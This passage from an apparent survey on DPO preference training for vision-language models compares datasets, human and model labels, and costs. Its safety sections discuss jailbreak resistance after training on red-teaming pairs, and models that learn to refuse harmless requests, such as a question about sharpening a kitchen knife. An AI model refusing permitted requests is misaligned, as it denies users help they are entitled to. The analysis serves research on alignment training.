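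Several open models answered existing questions, sometimes from blurred or noisy images. Another model pointed out flaws in the answers and rewrote them. A verifier then compared every original and rewritten answer with a reference answer. To pass, an answer had to imply the reference answer, include its important details, not contradict it and follow the instruction. Answers that passed became the chosen answers, and the rest became the rejected ones. This check ignored differences in style that did not affect whether an answer did what was asked.

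Some questions were so hard that no answer passed. The researchers trained the models on the existing pairs and tried these questions again. If there was still no passing answer, they showed the reference answer to the rewriting model. The final set has 89,000 pairs.

DPO on this dataset raised the scores of both Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all nine tests. The table compares this dataset with two others under the same training settings.

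| Preference data for Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | POPE | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 63.1 | 86.2 | 60.7 |
| VLFeedback | 81.4 | 60.6 | 84.7 | 60.7 |
| MMPR | 83.5 | 61.7 | 86.4 | 58.5 |
| Instruction-oriented pairs | 84.0 | 64.2 | 87.2 | 61.7 |

All three datasets improved conversation scores on LLaVA-Bench, but only the instruction-oriented pairs did so without lowering scores elsewhere. Most of the differences on MM-Vet are small enough that they could be due to chance, so the consistent direction across nine tests is better evidence than any single score. None of the nine tests measures whether models follow explicit constraints such as word limits, so the gains show that general answers improved but not that models follow such constraints more closely.

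Training on the full set of preference pairs made the older LLaVA-1.5-7B worse. Wang, Liao and colleagues suspect that its encoder could not pick up the image details described in the longer answers. After they removed answers longer than 150 words, training on the remaining pairs raised its MM-Vet score from 29.2 to 34.1.

### Open questions and standard tests

Zhao, Ding and colleagues wanted models to give fuller and more knowledgeable answers to open questions. Their dataset, OmniAlign-V, has 205,000 examples, including creative tasks and questions that require background knowledge. GPT-4o wrote most of the material. To test the results, they wrote MM-AlignBench, a set of 252 open questions. GPT-4o compares a model's answer to each question with Claude 3 Sonnet's, and the score is the share of the model's answers that it judges better.

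Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. Adding the new examples to the usual training data of a LLaVA-NeXT model with a 7B language model raised its MM-AlignBench score from 20.6 to 57.1, and DPO then raised it to 64.3. The supervised stage also improved MMMU from 44.1 to 46.8, MM-Vet from 41.8 to 47.7 and OCRBench from 56.2 to 58.9, while MMBench stayed about the same. Zhao, Ding and colleagues say that both stages preserve performance on standard tests, but their main results give those scores only for the supervised stage and so do not show whether DPO lowered them.

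In the DPO pairs, the chosen answers came from the OmniAlign-V dataset and the rejected answers came from a LLaVA-NeXT model that had not been trained on it. The LLaVA-NeXT model answered each question several times, and a language model then picked the answer that strayed furthest from the question as the rejected one. The table shows win rates before and after DPO, including on WildVision, a test based on real users' questions about images.

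| Model | MM-AlignBench | WildVision |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, usual data | 9.5 → 11.1 | 30.4 → 35.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, with OmniAlign-V | 57.1 → 64.3 | 29.6 → 41.8 |
| InternVL2-8B | 31.4 → 64.7 | 48.6 → 51.4 |

Zhao, Ding and colleagues conclude that DPO brings out conversational ability only if a model has already seen open-ended answers during supervised fine-tuning. The two LLaVA-NeXT models fit this explanation, but the one trained on the usual data starts at 9.5 here and 20.6 in the supervised comparison, so its results are hard to interpret. InternVL2 gained the most on MM-AlignBench without any supervised training on OmniAlign-V, though its developers may have used similar data.

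The choice of preference pairs also made a large difference for InternVL2. It scored 40.1 on MM-AlignBench after mixed preference optimisation, which used mostly reasoning pairs, and 64.7 when trained with pairs for open-ended questions.

### When a fuller answer breaks the instruction

Wang, Liao and colleagues give the example of a question asking whether an image contains a cat. They consider "Yes." a worse answer than a sentence saying that a grey cat is in the lower-left corner, and many people would agree. But if the question ends with an instruction to answer yes or no, as every MME question does, the sentence breaks the instruction and scores zero.

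If fuller answers are nearly always preferred in a dataset, a model can learn this mistake through the length shortcut described earlier. This probably happened to the version of Qwen-VL-Chat trained to prefer GPT-4V's answers. The same kind of trade-off may have occurred when Wang, Liao and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLFeedback. Its MM-Vet score rose from 29.2 to 32.8, but its POPE score dropped from 84.8 to 74.8. A bias towards answering "yes" or towards answering "no" could also have caused that drop.

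The remedy is similar to the one for image neglect, except that the instruction, rather than a second image, has to change which answer is preferred. If the dataset contains the cat question both as an open question and with a request for a single word, the full sentence can be the chosen answer to the open question and the rejected answer when one word is requested. Length alone then no longer identifies the better answer, so the model has to follow the request.

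Fuller answers do not have to conflict with following instructions. The instruction-oriented pairs raised Qwen2-VL's MME perception score from 1676.3 to 1687.4 even though they were designed to favour informative answers, perhaps because the verifier also checks whether an answer follows its instruction. OmniAlign-V includes 38,000 examples with constraints such as a limit of 15 words per sentence. In a supervised experiment, adding these examples raised the MM-AlignBench score from 23.4 to 36.5, so learning to follow instructions also made the answers more appealing to the grader.

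### Refusals depend on the share of safety data

Li and colleagues found that DPO on the whole VLFeedback dataset made no significant difference to safety, which they attribute to how few of the pairs concern safety. Only 2.6% of the dataset's instructions are meant to provoke harmful answers. If every instruction produced the same number of pairs, a training step with 256 pairs would include about seven from these instructions.

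They then trained Qwen-VL-Chat on only this red-teaming subset, which came from RTVLM, and tested it on different RTVLM examples of the same four kinds of request.

| Kind of request | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Racial bias | 6.38 | 7.89 |
| Politics | 6.89 | 7.24 |
| Reading CAPTCHAs | 7.44 | 8.31 |
| Jailbreaks using images | 2.14 | 5.31 |
| Average | 5.71 | 7.19 |

More than half of the improvement in the average came from better resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. In one example, the trained model declined to help create fake news. The training did not harm performance on MME perception.

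The whole dataset also contained these pairs, so they improved safety only when they made up a large enough share of the training. VLFeedback averages its ratings, which may have weakened their effect further. A harmful answer rated 5 for helpfulness, 5 for faithfulness and 1 for ethics averages 3.67, which beats the 3.33 of a refusal rated 1, 4 and 5. The subset still improved safety, so such cases cannot have dominated it.

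Training for other purposes can make a model more or less safe. POVID and HA-DPO raised LLaVA-1.5's average on the same test from 6.82 to 6.99 and 7.04, but both made its answers on politics worse. LLaVA-RLHF's average fell from 6.26 to 5.28, and its scores dropped on all four kinds of request.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPA-VL*, collected a larger dataset that covers many more kinds of harm, with 100,788 preference pairs in 53 categories, including fraud, privacy and dangerous information. Twelve models supplied the answers, and GPT-4V compared each pair for harmlessness and helpfulness, once in each order. An automatic safety classifier marked 42% of the rejected answers in the training set as unsafe, but also 12% of the chosen ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that training LLaVA-1.5 on these pairs made it safer and more helpful. Training on the human-labelled MM-RLHF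 dataset also improved conversation and safety.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can become safer on these tests by refusing more often. If the chosen answer in every safety pair is a refusal, the model can lower the loss by refusing anything that resembles a harmful request, such as a question about how to sharpen the kitchen knife in a photograph. To discourage this, the dataset also needs harmless requests like this one, with a useful answer chosen and a refusal rejected. SPA-VL may provide some of this contrast, because the classifier marked only about half of its questions as unsafe.

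There is little direct evidence on needless refusals in vision-language models after DPO. Li and colleagues' model probably did not begin refusing ordinary questions about images on a large scale, since a refusal would count as wrong on MME and its MME score was unchanged. But MME contains few requests that look dangerous, and the model's safety scores do not show whether a model that learned not to read CAPTCHAs also refuses to read a blurred street sign. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used helpfulness ratings, which do not separate refusals from other reasons an answer may be unhelpful.

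The evidence from text-only models is clearer. *Suan* (2026) tested eight language models and found that DPO and similar methods often made them refuse too much and become less useful. The paper traces the problem to these methods' gradients and proposes a different loss that doesn't require filtering the data. DPO can also reduce refusals. When Razin and colleagues used it to train a model mostly on pairs in which both responses were refusals, the model refused far fewer unsafe requests.

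The source of the refusals also matters. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two kinds of safety pairs for a small language model. When the chosen answers were refusals written by people, the model refused too often and lost other abilities. These problems did not appear when the model wrote the refusals itself, with a system prompt telling it to refuse. The report notes that the model was very unlikely to produce the human wording on its own, which fits the earlier argument for on-policy pairs. It has not been established whether the same holds for requests with images.

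Refusal can also be the right response when a model does not know the answer, for example when it is asked about a landmark it cannot identify. Supervised training on refusals often makes models decline questions they could have answered. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore uses preference training so that the model admits when it does not know but still answers when it does. Whether "I don't know" is the better answer depends on what the particular model has learned, so preference pairs built for one model may teach another to refuse needlessly.

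## Human-labelled against model-labelled preferences

A person or another model can judge which of two answers is better. Li and colleagues trained Silkie on GPT-4V's ratings and concluded that these labels improve a model more broadly than human labels. They based this on a small comparison with RLHF-V, a dataset in which people corrected hallucinations. Later work with broader human labels, and with labels from open models, suggests that much of the difference comes from the choice of questions and the source of the answers.

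### Correcting false passages by hand

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to correct answers instead of ranking them. Long descriptions are hard to rank because each may have its own strengths and mistakes. Even a clear ranking does not provide the right answer, so if both descriptions misread a clock, the model cannot learn the correct time from the ranking.

Yu and colleagues split the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer into three parts:

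$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is what people actually prefer, such as the correct time. $Y_s$ is a superficial pattern that happens to correlate with the labels, such as a favourite phrase, and $Y_n$ is random variation in wording. If an annotator changes only the false words, $Y_s$ and $Y_n$ should be very small.

The annotators corrected about 1,400 answers from Muffin, a vision-language model with a 13B language model. The corrected answers had an average of 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages, so most of the text in each pair was identical. To focus training on the corrections, Yu and colleagues changed how DPO computes an answer's log-probability:

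$$\log \pi(y \mid m,q) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid m,q,y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid m,q,y_{<i})\right], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$$

Here $y_u$ are the unchanged tokens and $y_c$ the corrected ones. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same. Yu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 5 and $\beta$ to 0.5. In an 80-token answer with eight corrected tokens, the corrected tokens then have 36% of the total weight, compared with 10% in ordinary DPO.

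Dividing by $N$ makes each step smaller, but it also keeps a pair contributing to training for longer. Suppose training makes each of the eight corrected tokens $e$ times more likely in the chosen answer and their counterparts $e$ times less likely in the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 0.5, ordinary DPO would then have a margin of 8, and the weight on the pair would fall from 0.5 to 0.0003. With segment weighting, the margin would be only 0.36 and the weight would be 0.41.

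Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, which has human-written answers, before the preference stage. The table shows the percentage of 146 answers in which human judges found a hallucination.

| Training | Any kind | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Muffin) | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| VQAv2 only | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| VQAv2, then plain DPO | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
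| VQAv2, then segment-weighted DPO | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

Half of the overall improvement came from VQAv2, before any preference training. The whole reduction in invented objects came from the preference pairs. Segment weighting contributed little, as its overall advantage over plain DPO was only three answers.

The RLHF-V model also relied less on what a scene usually contains. Many models invent common objects more often in typical surroundings, such as a person in a street. Across four kinds of scene, typical surroundings raised the hallucination rate for common objects by an average of 9.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 5.0 in GPT-4V, but only 1.7 in RLHF-V. On LLaVA-Bench, however, RLHF-V scored lower than Muffin for detailed description (75.3 against 79.7) and complex questions (91.6 against 97.7).

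Some types of human label can be much more effective than others. Yu and colleagues found that 200 of their human corrections reduced hallucination about as much as 2,200 human rankings from LLaVA-RLHF. The corrections started from Muffin's own answers and the rankings did not, which may explain part of the advantage.

### The comparison with 1,400 pairs from each source

Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on the 1,400 RLHF-V pairs and, separately, on 1,400 VLFeedback pairs. Each VLFeedback pair contained the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked answers to a randomly picked instruction.

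Training on RLHF-V's human corrections raised the MMHal-Bench score but lowered the scores on MME cognition and MM-Vet. Training on GPT-4V's rankings clearly raised the MME perception score and also raised the MM-Vet score, while MME cognition and MMHal-Bench scores stayed about the same. Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores after RLHF-V to its narrow scope, which they say is due to how long human annotation takes.

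This explanation is about which questions people had time to label, not how well they labelled them. RLHF-V consists of image descriptions and questions from one instruction collection, whereas VLFeedback also includes documents, medical images and misleading questions. If GPT-4V, rather than people, had corrected the Muffin answers in RLHF-V, the dataset would have been just as narrow.

The answers also came from different models. The rejected answers in RLHF-V contain Muffin's mistakes, which Qwen-VL-Chat may not make. If Li and colleagues sampled VLFeedback's 12 models equally often, GPT-4V answered about a third of the instructions and probably wrote many of the chosen answers. Qwen-VL-Chat therefore learned from GPT-4V's answers as well as its judgements.

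VLFeedback also had a much larger contrast within each pair. An RLHF-V pair differs in two or three passages, while the best and worst of VLFeedback's four answers may differ in length, style, detail and usefulness. The annotators' instructions also matter. RLHF-V's annotators removed false statements, whereas GPT-4V's average rating gave equal weight to helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics. As these criteria would suggest, RLHF-V improved the hallucination score and VLFeedback improved MM-Vet.

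The training set-up may have caused some of the damage. Li and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps. If they kept their usual batch of 256 pairs, the model went through each set of 1,400 pairs about 180 times. Yu and colleagues made only seven passes through RLHF-V, at a twentieth of the learning rate. Li and colleagues used low-rank adapters, which can tolerate higher rates, but 180 passes leave plenty of time for likelihood displacement and other side effects to develop. They also appear to have used plain DPO on the human corrections, without segment weighting, though the weighting probably would not have changed the result much.

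Another comparison favoured the human labels. Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.6-7B separately on 5,000 pairs from each of RLHF-V, VLFeedback and POVID. RLHF-V had grown to 5,700 examples by then, according to *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023). RLHF-V gave the best results, while VLFeedback and POVID performed about equally well. None of the models trained on the full or reduced datasets matched the original model on MM-Vet. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the datasets lacked the specialised knowledge needed to improve a model already much stronger than LLaVA-1.5.

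The two comparisons used different starting models and emphasised different tests, so they do not directly contradict each other. But together they show that GPT-4V's labels are not always better than human ones, even with the same number of pairs.

### Human rankings for a wide range of tasks

Human labels may improve only a few abilities because people have labelled only a few kinds of question. If so, broader human data should produce broader gains. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected such data for *MM-RLHF*. They grouped 10 million examples by image similarity and selected about 30,000 questions, including some from VLFeedback. The questions cover conversation, multiple choice, charts, mathematics, video and safety.

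GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open 72B models answered the questions about images and safety. More than 50 annotators then rated the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics, as GPT-4V did in VLFeedback, and ranked them overall. If all the answers were equally poor, an annotator wrote a correct one. If all were equally good, an annotator added errors to create a rejected answer. This produced more than 120,000 preference pairs.

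Zhang and colleagues trained on every pair of answers with different ranks and gave clearer preferences a larger $\beta$. Their reward model, which they had trained on the human rankings, scored both answers. If $\delta$ is the difference between the scores,

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_{\text{ori}}\,\big[1 + w\,(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big]$$

They set $\beta_{\text{ori}}$ to 0.1 and found that 0.5 worked well for both $w$ and $k$. With these values, $\beta$ is about 0.1 for a pair with almost no difference in score, 0.132 for a difference of 2, and never more than 0.15.

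Zhang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to make clear preferences count for more, whereas DA-DPO raised it to stop easy pairs from dominating. As in DA-DPO, the larger $\beta$ first increases a pair's influence, here by up to 50%, then reduces it once the gap between the log-ratios passes about 10. Which effect matters more depends on how far training goes.

The table shows results for LLaVA-OneVision 7B. MathVerse tests mathematics with diagrams, and MME-RealWorld uses high-resolution photographs. Risk identification measures how well the model recognises dangerous items in images.

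| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WildVision win rate | 15.2 | 37.2 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 90.7 | 97.9 |
| OCRBench | 62.3 | 69.3 |
| MathVerse | 16.37 | 18.53 |
| MMHal-Bench rating | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (lower is better) | 38.54 | 38.54 |
| MME-RealWorld, English | 48.36 | 46.95 |
| MME-RealWorld, Chinese | 54.01 | 53.39 |
| RealWorldQA | 66.41 | 65.75 |
| Average unsafe rate (lower is better) | 40.2 | 13.9 |
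| Risk identification | 82.0 | 76.0 |

The gains are broad, which suggests that human labels can do more than reduce hallucination, but they are uneven. OCRBench rose by seven points, while TextVQA, which also requires reading text in images, hardly changed (75.99 to 76.05). The model therefore probably did not become much better at reading in general. On MMHal-Bench, the rating rose sharply although the model hallucinated in the same number of answers as before, so the grader must have judged the answers more informative or better written. GPT-4o graded this test and the conversation tests, and it had also written some of the training answers.

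Two tests taken from VLGuard, which also supplied some of the training data, account for two-thirds of the fall in the average unsafe rate. On these tests, the rate fell from 60.4% to 10.6% for harmful requests with harmless images, and from 80.1% to 24.2% for harmful images. The drop in risk identification is equivalent to 30 of 500 answers. The model may have begun to refuse some questions about dangerous objects instead of identifying the objects, but nobody has tested this explanation.

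Zhang and colleagues say that performance on high-resolution images did not improve because the dataset contains few of them. That can explain why the scores did not rise, but not why they fell. The drops are small, however, and the effect varied between models. The 0.5B version of LLaVA-OneVision also lost up to a point on both parts of MME-RealWorld and on RealWorldQA. InternVL2-1B lost a point on the Chinese part of MME-RealWorld but improved from 33.61 to 36.58 on the English part and from 51.5 to 54.9 on RealWorldQA.

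These results do not isolate the effect of human labels either. Much stronger models wrote most of the answers, so LLaVA-OneVision could learn from their knowledge and style. The training also combined DPO with a supervised loss on the chosen answers, after a search over five weights for this loss and five learning rates. The changing $\beta$ was not essential, since a fixed $\beta$ improved most results in an experiment with a fifth of the data, especially for conversation and reading text.

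Zhang and colleagues also had LLaVA-OneVision write eight answers to each question and used different reward models to rank them. Better reward models helped only a little, and the results remained far below those from the human-ranked dataset. They conclude that small vision-language models cannot yet improve broadly by learning from their own answers. On some difficult multiple-choice questions, all eight answers were wrong, so no ranking could have put a correct answer first. The human-ranked dataset contained answers from stronger models and corrections by annotators, so its advantage may come more from better answers than from more accurate rankings.

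### Labels from open models

Much of the RLHF-V team later tried to replace human annotators with open models. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed that an open model judges whole answers poorly but can often check a single statement. Their method samples several answers from the model being trained. A language model splits each answer into claims, such as "the clock reads around 11:20", and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. An open vision-language model then answers these questions from the image.

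An answer loses one point for each claim for which "no" is more probable than "yes", and the higher-scoring answer becomes the chosen one. The researchers balanced the pairs so that chosen and rejected answers differed in average length by less than one word. But true claims earn no points, so an answer that repeats one correct detail can beat one of the same length that names ten things and gets one wrong. This may be why Lee found that RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the original model's but named fewer kinds of object.

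Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on labels from the 34B version of LLaVA-NeXT reduced the share of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucination from 54.5% to 10.5%. Training OmniLMM-12B on its own labels reduced the share from 19.4% to 4.5%. Human judges found hallucinations in 35.6% of OmniLMM-12B's answers on the RLHF-V study's 146-answer test, compared with 52.7% before training and 45.9% for GPT-4V. A model can therefore learn from its own judgements, at least about false statements, because checking one claim is easier than writing a whole description without errors.

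The most informative experiment compares human corrections with model-labelled pairs on the same RLHF-V questions. All three versions trained LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected by people | Original RLHF-V answers | 28.5% | 76.4 |
| Corrected by people | LLaVA's own | 25.7% | 73.3 |
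| LLaVA's own | LLaVA's own | 10.1% | 80.1 |

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the human-corrected answers were more accurate than LLaVA's own, but using them as the chosen answers gave much worse results. They suspect that the difference in writing style made it easy for the model to tell the chosen answer from the rejected one. They also note that RLHF-V's original answers came from a few models whose hallucinations had little in common with LLaVA's. In this experiment, the source of the answers mattered more than whether a person had checked them.

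Accurate labels still matter. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues changed only how they evaluated the answers. The table shows how often people agreed with the resulting labels, and the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last row uses the same number of pairs from VLFeedback, so its questions and answers are different.

| Labels | Human agreement | Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER accuracy |
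|---|---|---|---|
| Open model, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% | 80.5 |
| Smaller open model, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% | 75.2 |
| Open model, one score for each answer | 66.7% | 53.1% | 73.5 |
| GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback | 92.3% | 37.9% | 72.8 |

When each answer got one overall score, the labels were so poor that training hardly reduced hallucination on Object HalBench. Checking individual claims made the labels accurate enough to cut hallucination by more than half. But label accuracy cannot explain why GPT-4V's labels in VLFeedback gave worse results than the smaller open model's, since people agreed with GPT-4V's more often. More likely causes are that VLFeedback's answers come from many different models and that it emphasises helpfulness as well as accuracy.

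These tests mostly measure hallucination, so they do not show that claim-by-claim labels are better for every ability. On MMStar, which tests a wider range of abilities, LLaVA-1.5 improved from 33.3 to 35.4 and OmniLMM from 39.7 to 40.9. Training on both the open-model labels and RLHF-V's human corrections reduced hallucination more than training on the open-model labels alone.

### How often people and models agree

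In the first Silkie paper, GPT-4V agreed with people on an average of 83.1% of 100 comparisons. Li and colleagues repeated the check a year later with 200 comparisons and found 76% agreement, which was also how often people agreed with each other. Chance could explain the drop from 83.1%, since the standard errors are about four and three percentage points. On 200 comparisons involving potentially harmful requests, GPT-4V agreed with people 71% of the time, and people agreed with each other 69% of the time.

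Equal agreement does not mean the labels are correct. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and two people make mistakes independently, at the same rate. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so 76% agreement implies that each mislabels about 14% of pairs. GPT-4V would have the same error rate under these assumptions. In practice, errors are not independent, because some images confuse everyone and GPT-4V may repeatedly favour the same style.

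The 92.3% agreement that Yu and colleagues report for VLFeedback is not comparable with these figures. They asked people whether the chosen answer was at least as good as the rejected one, so ties counted as agreement.

Zhang and colleagues argue that even strong models are clearly worse than human experts at judging answers. They tested GPT-4o on 170 pairs from 50 questions in MM-RLHF, and it matched the human ranking on 74% of the pairs. It matched on every pair for only half of the questions. The 74% is almost the same as the accuracy that Li and colleagues considered good enough for GPT-4V. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4V's accuracy with ordinary disagreement between people, whereas Zhang and colleagues treated the experts' rankings as correct. Without a second set of expert rankings for the same pairs, it is hard to say how much of the remaining 26% was due to errors by GPT-4o.

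GPT-4o's accuracy also varied with the kind of question. It matched the experts in 95% of pairs with long answers, 69% of those from multiple-choice questions and 56% of those with short answers. Each category had ten questions, so these figures are rough. GPT-4o may have done worse on short answers because judging them depends almost entirely on interpreting the image correctly, whereas long answers contain many other clues to their quality.

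Model labellers can fail to notice that a question is unanswerable. In one geometry problem, the image and text did not contain enough information to work out the length of a side. Two models tried anyway, and GPT-4o ranked one of their wrong answers highest. The human annotators recognised that the problem could not be solved. If a dataset contains many such labels, DPO will teach a model to answer confidently when it should point out that information is missing.

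Wrong labels also limit how strongly DPO can separate good answers from bad ones. If a labeller gets a certain kind of pair right with probability $a$, and the model cannot tell which labels are wrong, the loss is lowest when the margin is

$$\hat r_w - \hat r_l = \log \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Label noise limits the reward margin that DPO learns between the preferred and rejected responses to the log-odds that a label is right. This is 1.05 if 74% of the labels are right and 2.94 if 95% are. A model that memorises individual pairs can exceed these limits, but then it also learns the labelling mistakes.

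Random errors of this size can make DPO much less effective. When Li, Lin and Pei swapped a quarter of the labels in their conversation dataset, DPO lost about half of its gain on MT-Bench. A labelling model's errors could do less damage than random ones if they mostly occur when the answers are almost equally good, or more if they consistently favour long answers or the same misreading of an image.

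None of these studies trained one model twice on the same large set of answers, once with human labels and once with a model's labels. MM-RLHF would suit such a test because it already has expert rankings. If GPT-4o's 74% agreement held for the whole dataset, relabelling it with GPT-4o would reverse about 31,000 of the 120,000 preferences. If the answers, loss and training settings stayed the same, any difference in results would come from the labels.

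### What labels cost

GPT-4V's labels are much cheaper than human ones, but the published figures do not agree on how much cheaper, and the discrepancy comes from the human price. Li and colleagues put the cost of VLFeedback at $0.004 per instruction. This fits their figure of $0.0003 for each quality of each answer, since rating three qualities of four answers costs $0.0036.

| Source of the human price | Human cost per sample | Ratio to GPT-4V |
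|---|---|---|
| Comparison table in the VLFeedback paper | $0.50 | 125 |
| $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons, reported for LLaVA-RLHF | $0.30 | 75 |
| Implied by "1/45" of the human cost, in the text of the VLFeedback paper | $0.18 | 45 |

All three figures refer to the same human dataset. They also compare different units, because one VLFeedback instruction produces almost five preference pairs on average, while one LLaVA-RLHF sample is a single comparison. GPT-4V costs about $0.0008 per pair, so the human comparisons are roughly 220 to 600 times as expensive.

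More careful human labelling costs even more. Zhang and colleagues say in one place that their annotators spent more than eight minutes on each question with long answers, and in another that they spent six. The 9,575 such questions about images would therefore take roughly 960 to 1,280 hours. At $10 an hour, the average rate Yu and colleagues paid for checking image descriptions, these questions alone would cost about $10,000 to $13,000 to label, compared with about $330 for the whole of VLFeedback.

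Using open models also costs money. Collecting the data for RLAIF-V's 7B model took 48 hours on eight A100 processors, while DPO training took six hours. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, the 16,000 instructions would cost about $770, or nearly five cents each. That is about 12 times VLFeedback's figure per instruction for GPT-4V, but it includes the cost of generating the answers, which VLFeedback's figure leaves out.

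Zhang and colleagues suggest using their reward model alongside human annotators to reduce the cost of future datasets. Trained on the human rankings, the model agreed with experts on 85% of the 170 test pairs, against 74% for GPT-4o. It agreed with them on all pairs with long answers, but on only 71% of those with short answers and 66% of those about safety. Using the model for long answers could therefore save annotators the most time, since these take longest to judge, and let them concentrate on short answers and safety.
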